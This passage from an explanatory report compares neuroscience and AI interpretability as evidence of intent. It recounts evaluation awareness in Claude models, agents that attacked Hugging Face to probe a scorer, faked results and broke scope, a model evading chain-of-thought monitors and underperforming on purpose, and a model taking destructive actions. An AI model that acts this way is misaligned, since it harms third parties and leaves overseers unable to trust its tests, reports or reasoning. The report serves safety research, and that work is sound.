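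Even a direction that passes every test may not be what normally produces the behaviour. If a researcher gets a man drunk and he starts a fight, this does not show that alcohol caused an assault he committed while sober. Similarly, strong steering may produce the behaviour by pushing activations to values they never reach in ordinary use. Removing the direction from the model's ordinary activations gives better evidence, because it tests whether the behaviour depends on something the model was already computing.

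### Brain injuries before crimes

Nobody can remove a single direction from a person's brain activity, but some people develop a brain lesion, an area of damage such as a tumour or a wound. If a man with no criminal record starts stealing soon after a tumour develops, the order of events is some evidence that the tumour contributed. Darby and colleagues (2018) searched for a pattern in published reports of such cases. According to *The origins of evil*, a later analysis of their data, 17 of the people were known to have committed antisocial acts after the lesion.

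The study used lesion network mapping, a method for studying symptoms that can follow damage in different parts of the brain. Researchers mark each person's lesion on a standard map of the brain. They then use scans of healthy people at rest (1,000 in this study) to find regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at the damaged spot. Regions that turn up for many of the lesions form the network. *Functional and structural lesion network mapping in neurological and psychiatric disorders*, a systematic review, lists 40 published cases in the study, 17 of them in the criminal behaviour group.

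The network that Darby and colleagues found mainly overlapped with regions involved in moral decisions. *The origins of evil* reanalysed the same 17 lesions using 143 earlier fMRI experiments with more than 5,900 people who showed antisocial behaviour. The researchers mapped which regions tended to be active alongside each damaged area during tasks. The maps for different lesions overlapped by at most 29.4%, which they interpret as substantial variation between the cases.

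*Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* studied patients who had become aggressive after a brain injury. Their lesions fell into two groups. One group of 47 lesions centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the lower front of the brain near the midline. Its network closely resembled an earlier map based on 40 lesions linked to criminal behaviour. This group included 25 of the 30 patients with reported criminal behaviour, which is good evidence that the location of damage matters.

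But the other 22 patients in that group had no reported criminal behaviour. Predicting crime from the location of the damage would have been right for 53% of these patients, all of whom were already known to be aggressive. The share would presumably be lower among everyone with damage in the same place, most of whom may never become aggressive.

Case reports cannot show how much lower, because doctors rarely publish a report about a patient with a tumour who goes on obeying the law. If 10,000 people had damage in the network and 20 of them then committed crimes, a collection of published cases might contain all 20 and none of the others. The damage would then look like a reliable cause of crime.

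A lesion that impairs judgement may also damage memory and language, and the person may lose a job, start drinking or take strong medication. Any of these could lead to an offence. So lesion studies support the claim that damage to certain networks can contribute to criminal behaviour, but they do not show that uninjured offenders, such as the men in New Mexico, offend because the same networks work differently in them.

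### Weak currents through the scalp

Researchers can experiment on people using transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, usually one or two milliamps for about 20 minutes. The anode, or positive electrode, is supposed to make the neurons beneath it slightly more active, and the cathode, or negative electrode, slightly less. A control group receives sham stimulation, in which researchers switch off the current after a short time so that participants feel the same tingling at the start. Because researchers assign participants to the groups at random, it is easier to attribute differences between the groups to the current than to attribute differences between patients with and without lesions to the lesions.

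The combined results do not show that tDCS reduces aggression. *A Meta‐Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (Denson, Choy and colleagues, 2025) pooled 93 results from 25 sham-controlled experiments on anger and aggression. The researchers had predicted a reduction, but the overall effect was −0.03 standard deviations, almost zero. Separate analyses of three prefrontal regions, including the ventromedial region from the lesion studies, also found no effect.

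The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.30 to 0.24, so a small effect in either direction remains possible. Denson and colleagues warn that the original experiments had low statistical power, meaning they were too small to detect modest effects reliably. A fairly large one, Choy, Tan and Wong's *The Effect of Multi-Session Prefrontal Cortical Stimulation on Aggression* (2023), gave 47 healthy adults real stimulation and 41 sham stimulation on three consecutive days. By a standard formula, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, twice the largest effect that the interval allows.

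Individual studies sometimes find an unwelcome effect. *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Hortensius and colleagues in which 80 healthy volunteers each wrote an essay and then received insults about it from a fictitious partner. In the group with an anode over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and a cathode over the right, people who were angrier about the insults behaved more aggressively. The researchers did not find this in the groups with the opposite arrangement or sham stimulation. But with only about 27 people in each group, a finding that also depends on how angry people were could easily be due to chance.

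The absence of an average effect also does not prove that the targeted regions have no role in aggression. The current spreads through the scalp, skull and neighbouring brain tissue, and researchers usually do not measure how much it changes the activity of the intended neurons. Stimulation might also affect only one type of aggression, and averaging across types could hide that effect. Gramegna, Barbieri and Bolognini (2025), in *Dissociating prefrontal contribution to reactive and proactive aggression*, designed a sham-controlled experiment with 30 healthy adults to separate angry responses to provocation from aggression used to gain something.

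Steering avoids several of the problems with tDCS experiments, because a researcher knows which numbers in the model she changed and can run the same input with and without the change. But both kinds of experiment usually measure behaviour in a test that the researchers designed. Researchers would need to follow offenders after release to show that tDCS prevents violence, and track a model's behaviour in ordinary use to show that steering prevents deception.

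## Reports on released models and real incidents

Developers have begun to examine the internals of models before releasing them. Anthropic has done so for its Claude models since September 2025 and has found that they often recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic has mostly responded by interpreting its other tests more cautiously, and it still bases its overall risk judgements largely on the models' behaviour. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, outside investigators inferred the agents' motive from text the agents had written, without using activations. OpenAI has since reported that such text reveals less about its newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

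### Models that recognise a test

A prisoner has good reason to behave well in front of a parole board, so his conduct there is weak evidence of how he will behave after release. A language model may also respond differently when its input looks like a test, which developers call evaluation awareness. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic had an automated auditor question it in invented scenarios. In about 13% of the conversations, the model wrote something that suggested it had recognised a test.

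A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in Sonnet 4.5's activations. Its researchers found directions linked to recognising a test and suppressed them by steering. Sonnet 4.5 then behaved worse in some tests, which suggests that some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, lists the evaluations Anthropic ran while steering the model to suppress its recognition of tests. They include automated audits, scenarios in which an agent could act against its instructions, tests of deception and flattery, and LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. If a model hid dangerous knowledge whenever it recognised a test, its LAB-Bench score should rise under steering. A fall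 could mean that the steering had damaged the model's general ability.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents, quotes the main result in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing recognition led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour and had limited effects on the other tests. The model cooperated more often with users who wanted to misuse it and with harmful system prompts, the instructions a business gives a model before the conversation starts.

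Anthropic offers two explanations for the effect of the steering. Opus 4.6 may behave better in tests than in real use, in which case the tests understate the risk of misuse. Alternatively, the model may detect misuse partly by recognising when a request looks staged, since a contrived request is suspicious whoever sends it. In that case, the steering removed a defence that the model has in real use, and the ordinary tests are accurate.

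Mowshowitz says it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right. One way would be to apply the same steering while the model answers harmful requests from real users. If the model recognises only tests, the steering would have little to suppress in these conversations, and refusals should hardly change. If recognition helps the model spot misuse in general, refusals should fall.

The limited effects on the other tests are only partly reassuring, because Opus 4.6 may still have recognised many of the tests in which its behaviour stayed the same. According to Mowshowitz's summary, steering made the model write less about being tested but had little effect on recognition that it left unwritten.

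### Labelled components in Claude Mythos

Anthropic searched for a wider range of internal signs in Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a reader's notes on the system card, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and gave the resulting components labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find which components mattered for a particular output, they calculated how much the output would change if each component's activity changed slightly. This is a quick approximation to steering the components one at a time.

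Anthropic also used the components during training. According to the same reader's notes in *Section 4b*, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged some of them based on components linked to reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress.

Anthropic ran similar analyses on Claude Opus 4.7. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that analyses of the model's internals "indicate" it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This finding bears directly on intent. A log can show that a model deleted a folder without permission, but not whether it mistook the folder for one it was allowed to delete. Vilares and colleagues tried to make a similar distinction between mental states when they scanned people in the smuggling game.

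The finding depends on what the components respond to, and a component linked to transgression might respond to any deletion. Researchers could check this by having the model delete the same folder with permission. If the component were just as active then, its activity would not be evidence that the model represented the original deletion as breaking a rule.

### How much the findings counted

Anthropic used behavioural tests to compare Mythos 5 with its other models. Mythos 5 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all earlier Claude models. Anthropic qualifies this result with evidence from the model's internals. This evidence shows that the model may know it is misbehaving in some of the remaining cases, and that it does not always say so when it recognises a test.

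Anthropic states its overall judgement in words. The review *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes the company as putting the risk from misalignment for Opus 4.8 at "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Such a verbal judgement resembles structured professional judgement in forensic psychiatry. Nobody can check the calibration of "very low" as they could for a numerical forecast.

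Even evidence in plain text can be hard to interpret. The same review reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos did, but data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite. Anthropic appeared confident that the Petri result was wrong, and the company may be right. Still, the two measures disagreed even though both counted remarks that anyone with the transcripts could read. When a model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down, the recognition is harder to measure and verify.

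Anthropic's researchers produced all these findings about internals. Mowshowitz and other reviewers can question the reasoning in a system card but can't rerun the experiments, because Anthropic does not publish its models' weights. Cooney and colleagues were able to find what looked like an error in the code for an early deception probe because that code and the weights of the Llama model were public.

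### Probes that detect misuse of Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that read Gemini's activations as it processes a user's messages and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has put probes informed by this work into public versions of Gemini. They detect what a user is asking for, so a low score is not evidence of what Gemini itself is disposed to do.

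Misuse is easier to detect than deception because the evidence is in the input. Researchers can usually read a request and agree on whether the user wants help with an attack, but Smith and colleagues doubted whether many of the standard examples of a model's lies were lies.

Even so, the probes lost accuracy when the inputs changed, especially when they were long. If a harmful request takes up 50 tokens of a 100-token message, and each of those tokens scores 4 while the others score 0, the average score is 2. The same request in a 10,000-token document averages 0.02, which is far below any sensible threshold. The researchers designed probes that give more weight to the highest-scoring tokens, and these worked better on long inputs. Handling other changes, such as conversations with many turns or users who actively try to evade detection, also required more varied training examples.

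The researchers got the best results for a given cost by using a probe as a filter and having a language model read the text when the probe was uncertain. They conclude that changes in the input remain a difficult problem for probes and for language models used as classifiers.

The conclusion acknowledges other limits. The study covers only users' inputs, so it does not test whether a probe could stop a model partway through a harmful answer. Many of the results have large margins of error, so the researchers do not recommend any single design. Gemini's developers also did the testing themselves.

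### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, which tests how well agents can attack software in a closed environment. In each task, an agent had to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a specific weakness in a program. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face held data related to such tests, so the obvious explanation was that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

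Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded instead that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Two of the researchers work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

They argue that an answer key would not have helped the agents much, because within hours of starting to exchange messages the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But the agents had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. If it did, they would have to make a false solution look genuine to pass, and for this they needed to know what the scorer examined. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check.

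The investigators then studied what the agents had written. They had over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought. They used an AI model to tag the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, and one agent could get several tags.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
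|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The figures in the first two rows are too close to separate the two explanations. When the program had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. But an agent could look for records of earlier attempts either to copy an answer or to learn how the scorer had judged those attempts, so some of the 30 may belong with the 60.

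Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these tags carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the tagging, was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents' situation is therefore stronger evidence than the count of motives, because it explains why the attack continued after the agents had the flags.

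OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), puts more emphasis on the agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online, which it gives as a primary driver. It adds that, in many cases, reasoning about the scorer kept agents working on Hugging Face days after they had found the flag. The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ over whether to describe the agents as looking for answers or for a way to deceive the scorer. Looking for a way to deceive the scorer suggests a more serious disposition.

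### Knowledge, disposition and circumstances

The transcripts show more clearly what the agents knew. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. At least one agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out. Under the Model Penal Code, most of this conduct would look more like knowledge than recklessness.

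To judge whether the agents had a lasting disposition to behave this way, OpenAI reviewed the main model's training records. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how agents probed off-limits parts of their environment more often over the course of one training run. Some of these attempts earned rewards, which would have strengthened the habit. OpenAI searched for this pattern after the incident, with monitors it had adjusted to catch the kinds of behaviour involved. Such a search can help explain the incident, but it does not show that OpenAI could have predicted it.

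The same report shows how much depended on circumstances. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up in the messages. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave the model the instructions and software that it uses in its released coding product, and the model's tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. The company calls the incident an outlier for reasons like these. But a small change in circumstances could bring the behaviour back, and a developer can't anticipate every task that customers will set.

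### What the investigators could not examine

Wijk and colleagues worked from messages and transcripts, and OpenAI describes reviews of written reasoning, actions and final outputs. Neither group reports using activations. The outside team could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

They could not use replay because they lacked access to the model. With access, they could have returned an agent to the moment before it joined the attack and told it that the scorer checked only the flag. If agents then stopped joining, that would be much better evidence about their motive than the reasons they gave. If they still joined, something else would have to explain it, perhaps the influence of the other agents.

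OpenAI also chose the dates and agreed seven questions with Wijk and colleagues, who did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and they state that they disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. They also say the company supplied more data when they asked. The first set of about 285 transcripts contained only around 30% of the relevant activity, while the final set contained over 90%.

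A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, still objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that American transport accident investigators have. METR itself has called for wider inquiries into whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026).

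### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's chain of thought is useful evidence because the model uses it to reason. Each new token depends on the text so far, so a model that solves a long problem this way has to write down at least some of the steps. But the model also does a great deal of calculation between tokens. It can reach a simple conclusion there without writing it down, and its chain of thought may leave out a reason that influenced the result.

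In the Hugging Face case, the agents were probably more candid in their reasoning than in the record of their actions. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents faked results, mostly in small tests of ways to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues also searched for agents that planned to disguise their reasoning and found none. They don't know why, but OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may never have learned to write their reasoning as if a scorer would read it.

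A search of written reasoning can find only what an agent has written down. The investigators found only a few weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks, and warned that they might have missed stronger ones. Their first search for deception had missed the faked results. One investigator, in a post archived by The Code, thought the team had a fairly good overall picture of the agents' reasoning but expected such work to get harder.

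A week after the two accounts came out, OpenAI reported evidence of this in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra. The company said the new model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A passage of the system card in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* defines monitorability as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information when it misbehaves. Astra was less likely to include such information, and it was better at controlling what its reasoning contained when instructed to do so. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on this kind of control, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

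OpenAI tested monitoring of Astra in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it pushed the model to evade the monitors. In the adversarial tests, Astra could do badly on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text. The company thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which a model can do without writing out the steps.

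OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the system that raised the flags relies on written reasoning, part of this drop could come from weaker detection. For example, if each model misbehaved 100 times and the system caught 80 of Sol's bad acts but only 40 of Astra's, the number of flags would also fall by half. OpenAI's other tests of behaviour point to a real improvement, but its size is uncertain.

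These results come from OpenAI's own tests. The finding about monitoring is easier to believe than the finding about behaviour because it is unwelcome to the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026) reports that in 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put their names to a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

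Astra's looped transformer has added to the concern. It passes its activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes a token. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts said they feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until models did most of their reasoning where people could not see it. They said the loops had not necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

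OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought, and it already has one that works on internals. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a way to estimate which components of a model contributed to a bad answer. A tool like this might show whether components linked to the scorer contributed to an agent's decision to attack. But it starts from an output that someone has already identified as bad, so it can't by itself find misconduct that a monitor has missed.

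## Arguments about whether full access closes the gap

Some researchers expect that complete access to a model will eventually reveal what it intends. Others think the hard part is interpreting the recordings, and that more access does little to help. Both sides agree that access removes several problems that still limit brain research, but they disagree about how much of the inferential gap those problems caused.

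### What full access removes

The New Mexico researchers used a slow blood signal to record one region of each man's brain during about 20 mistakes. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a note comparing the two fields, explains that researchers studying an artificial network can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, often millions. The recordings have no noise, and the neurons don't fatigue. Even a complete map of a brain's connections would not show how strong each one is, whereas a developer has all of a model's weights. An assessor can also run the same model again in changed circumstances, which a parole board cannot do with a prisoner.

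Removing noise may help less than expected. In the earlier example of an unreliable scan, the true correlation between cingulate activity and reoffending was 0.3, so even a noiseless scan would account for only 9% of the variation in who reoffends. The other 91% comes from things that cingulate activity doesn't capture. Someone assessing a model can also record everything else inside it, but then has to work out which recordings matter.

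Kording (2011) suggested in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* that molecular biology might improve neural recording so much that the bottleneck in neuroscience would shift from getting data to interpreting it. Interpretation is already the bottleneck for assessors of AI models.

### Reverse inference

Researchers often interpret activity in a brain region by looking up what else activates it. If studies of reward find activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and a new task also activates the striatum, they conclude that people found the task rewarding. One team that scanned rats concluded in this way that suckling pups is more rewarding than cocaine. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), examined this reasoning, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. It isn't logically valid, because other processes may activate the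 same region, but it can still provide some evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) · P(X) / [P(Z | X) · P(X) + P(Z | not X) · P(not X)]

X is the mental process and Z is activity in the region. P(X) is the probability the researcher assigned to the process before seeing the scan, and P(X | Z) is the probability afterwards.

Poldrack applied the formula to Broca's area, a region at the front left of the brain linked to language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 19.1% of the comparisons that involved language (166 of 869) and 8.5% of those that did not (199 of 2,353). A researcher who initially put the probability that language was involved at 50% should raise it to 69% after seeing activity there. A researcher who started at 10% should raise it to only about 20%.

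The ratio of the two rates, 19.1% to 8.5%, is a Bayes factor of about 2.3. By convention, a value between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and a value above 10 is strong. Poldrack found that smaller regions were more informative. A cube 4 millimetres wide at the same point gave a Bayes factor of 4.5, and one 40 millimetres wide gave 1.7.

An assessor who reads the label on a sparse autoencoder component makes the same kind of inference. Suppose a component labelled "deception" is active in 80% of a model's deceptive replies and 4% of its honest ones. The Bayes factor is 20, which counts as strong evidence. If the assessor already thought a reply had a 50% chance of being deceptive, activity in the component would raise the probability to 95%. If only one reply in a thousand is deceptive, the probability rises to about 2%, for the same reason that most alarms from a probe are false when lies are rare.

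The 4% also depends on which honest replies the assessor uses for comparison. When the software model in the earlier example reported that all tests had passed, it may have lied or misread the results. Honest mistakes about failed tests have much in common with lies about them, including the subject. If the component is active in 40% of such mistakes, the Bayes factor falls to 2, and the label provides little evidence that the model lied rather than misread the results.

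Poldrack had to rely on published studies, but an assessor can run a model on a million texts and count exactly how often the component is active. To work out the rate for deceptive replies, however, she must already know which replies are deceptive, and Smith and colleagues found this hard to establish even in standard test sets.

Labels can also be too coarse. Poldrack's database sorted experiments into broad categories such as attention, memory and language, which are unlikely to match how the mind is organised. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, raises a related problem with a component in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters people. A person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. So the component might correspond to a habit, a concept or a goal, and the label alone does not show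 which.

### Several explanations for one network

Researchers can also try to work out the procedure a network uses to reach an answer, rather than label its parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the evidence identifies a single procedure. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. These are two of several methods that give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

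Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit, or part of the network, to see which could compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps that fit the recorded activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for neurons that could carry out the steps of each. To test a match, researchers replace those neurons' values with their values for a different input, then check whether the output changes as the procedure predicts. Both procedures passed this test perfectly, with 159 successful matches between them. Changing the network's activations therefore couldn't distinguish between the two procedures.

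The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond four didn't reduce it further. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either, because many were equally simple.

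These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not occur in larger models. But they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear would have to show why. They also found it in a larger network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The last few layers of that network alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

For XOR, the choice of explanation hardly matters, since there are only four combinations of inputs and every explanation gives the right answer for each. But a language model will receive inputs that nobody has tested, and explanations that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on the new ones. Suppose the software model falsely reports success in an assessor's tests. One explanation is that it does so whenever a job has run too long, and another is that it does so whenever nobody seems to be checking. If all the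 test jobs were both long and unchecked, the two explanations fit equally well, but they give opposite forecasts for a long job that a customer will check.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that the test of swapping activations can be far too easy to pass. The test requires a rule for translating between a network's activations and the steps of a procedure. Researchers usually allow only linear rules, which look for each step along particular directions in the activations, as a linear probe does. Sutter and colleagues proved that if there is no limit on the rule's complexity, any procedure for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof needs a few further assumptions, mainly that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can still lead to every possible output.

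They also tested this on trained language models and ones with random weights. The models had to finish a sentence in which two friends find something and one hands it over, so the right answer is the other friend's name. The procedure they tested has one step in the middle, which records whether the giver was named first or second. In models with random weights, which can't do the task at all, a complicated translation rule made the swaps work as predicted 100% of the time. The rule also matched the procedure to small trained models that had never learned the task, though less accurately.

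Researchers who allow any translation rule can find whatever they look for in a model, much as a long enough codebook can turn any string of letters into any message, because the message is in the codebook. Much of the procedure that Sutter and colleagues "found" in the random models was probably in the translation rule. Linear rules largely avoid this problem, and came close to a perfect match only after a model had been fully trained. But models don't necessarily store information linearly, and researchers have evidence that some of it is stored in other ways, so allowing only linear rules may cause them to miss what a model is doing.

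The proof shows only that a matching rule exists, so it is less damaging than it sounds. Researchers may be unable to find that rule from limited data, and if they do find it, it may fail on new inputs. In the experiments, however, they did find such rules and scored them on examples held out of training.

### Finding structure where there is none

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found active voxels in the salmon because it tested so many voxels. If a scan has 100,000 voxels and each has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing active through noise, about 100 will appear active. Neuroscientists can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they test many voxels.

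*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar failures with AI models. In one demonstration, the researchers gave BERT, an early language model, random weights, so it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and trained a simple probe on the activations. The probe predicted better than chance whether a review was positive.

The probe could detect praise in reviews even though the model's weights were random, because different words still produce different activations and the probe can learn which ones go with praise. Its success shows that the activations contain information about the review, but not that the model uses it. Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found components that seemed interpretable.

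Correcting for the number of tests removes only the easiest of these cases. In harder ones, the result is much better than chance but no better than the same method gets from a random network. *The Dead Salmons* recommends also running every analysis on randomised versions of the model. Suppose a deception probe has an AUC of 0.95 on a trained model and 0.90 on the same model with random weights. Most of its success then comes from the words in the replies, which a text monitor could use more easily. Twenty randomised versions can be enough for the comparison. If the real model scores higher than all of them, the probability of that happening by luck is one in 21, just under the usual 5% limit.

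Neuroscientists can't make this comparison, because nobody can copy a prisoner's brain and scramble the copy's connections. With AI models, complete access helps narrow the interpretive gap if researchers make the comparison. But complete data don't guarantee agreement, and *The Dead Salmons* cites an influential study in which research groups got different results from the same brain scans and research question.

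### The microprocessor test

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the popular belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data. Jonas and Kording chose a microprocessor because engineers understand how one works at every level, so they could check whether an analysis had given the right answer. They simulated a chip from early home computers, recorded its activity while it ran three video games, and applied common neuroscience methods to it.

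In one experiment, the researchers removed the transistors one at a time to imitate brain lesions. Removing certain transistors stopped one game and left the other two running. Each of these transistors carries out a very simple operation that the other games happened not to need, though a neuroscientist might have concluded that the transistors were responsible for the game that stopped. The methods found real patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information, even though the researchers could record the whole chip.

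A component that seems to control deception could mislead an assessor in the same way. It might do something more general, such as keeping track of what another person has been told, which a model needs for most lies and many honest tasks. An assessor who tested the component only on lies would not discover this broader role.

The experiment is weaker evidence about methods designed for neural networks, some of which have done better. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge component, for example, the model talked about the bridge. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their tools quickly find what they are looking for, and should try them on artificial networks first. Researchers can test interpretability tools on model organisms in a similar way, because they know which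 trait they planted, just as Jonas and Kording knew how the chip worked. The tools have so far found the planted trait in some models and not in others.

### Radical interpretation

Philosophers had asked much earlier whether complete knowledge of someone's body would settle what he thinks. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system, and must work out from this his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words, about which we know nothing yet. The physical facts include the mass and charge of every particle in him, the fields around them and his whole physical history. According to Lewis, they also include how one fact about Karl depends on another, and so what he would do if things were different. An assessor who replays a model collects this last kind of fact.

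Lewis thought an interpreter could read Karl's mind from the physical facts only with the help of principles that connect the two. One is a principle of charity: Karl believes and wants what we would believe and want if we had lived his life. Another is that his beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour. If he raises his arm, the right interpretation includes beliefs and desires that gave him some reason to raise it.

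The principle of charity is hard to apply to an AI model because it assumes that Karl shares our basic values and our way of learning from experience. An assessor checking a model for hidden goals can't assume that it shares our values, because that is what she wants to find out. Chalmers also warns that principles of human psychology may be misleading when applied to AI. So the assessor has better data about the model than anyone has about Karl, but weaker grounds for interpreting those data.

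Lewis (1983) later thought, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic" way, because what Karl's states amount to depends partly on others of his kind. It is unclear what a model's kind would be. It could be other copies of the same model, the company's earlier models, or the people who wrote the text it learned from.

Other philosophers doubted that there is only one correct answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that several incompatible translations of a person's language could fit all the evidence, and Donald Davidson, Lewis and Daniel Dennett each dealt with similar uncertainty about beliefs. For example, a man who goes out in the rain without an umbrella may think it is dry outside or may like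 getting wet, and his behaviour on that occasion doesn't show which. Méloux and colleagues found a narrower version of this problem with the XOR network.

Davidson posed the problem a year before Lewis, but allowed the interpreter to use only Karl's behaviour. Chalmers points out that this makes Davidson's version a behavioural form of interpretation, while Lewis's version also allows evidence about internal mechanisms. This is similar to the difference between black-box and white-box assessment.

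Chalmers adds a third version, for computers, in which the task is to work out what a system believes and wants from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus facts about its environment. Lewis had said that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, since nobody has that much knowledge of a person. Chalmers thinks that interpreting an AI is much closer to a real-life task, because developers have nearly all of the relevant facts. He proposes a research program he calls thought logging, in which a second system would keep a running list of a model's main goals and judgements. For a chess program, the log might record a goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a particular queen move wins, then a goal of making that move.

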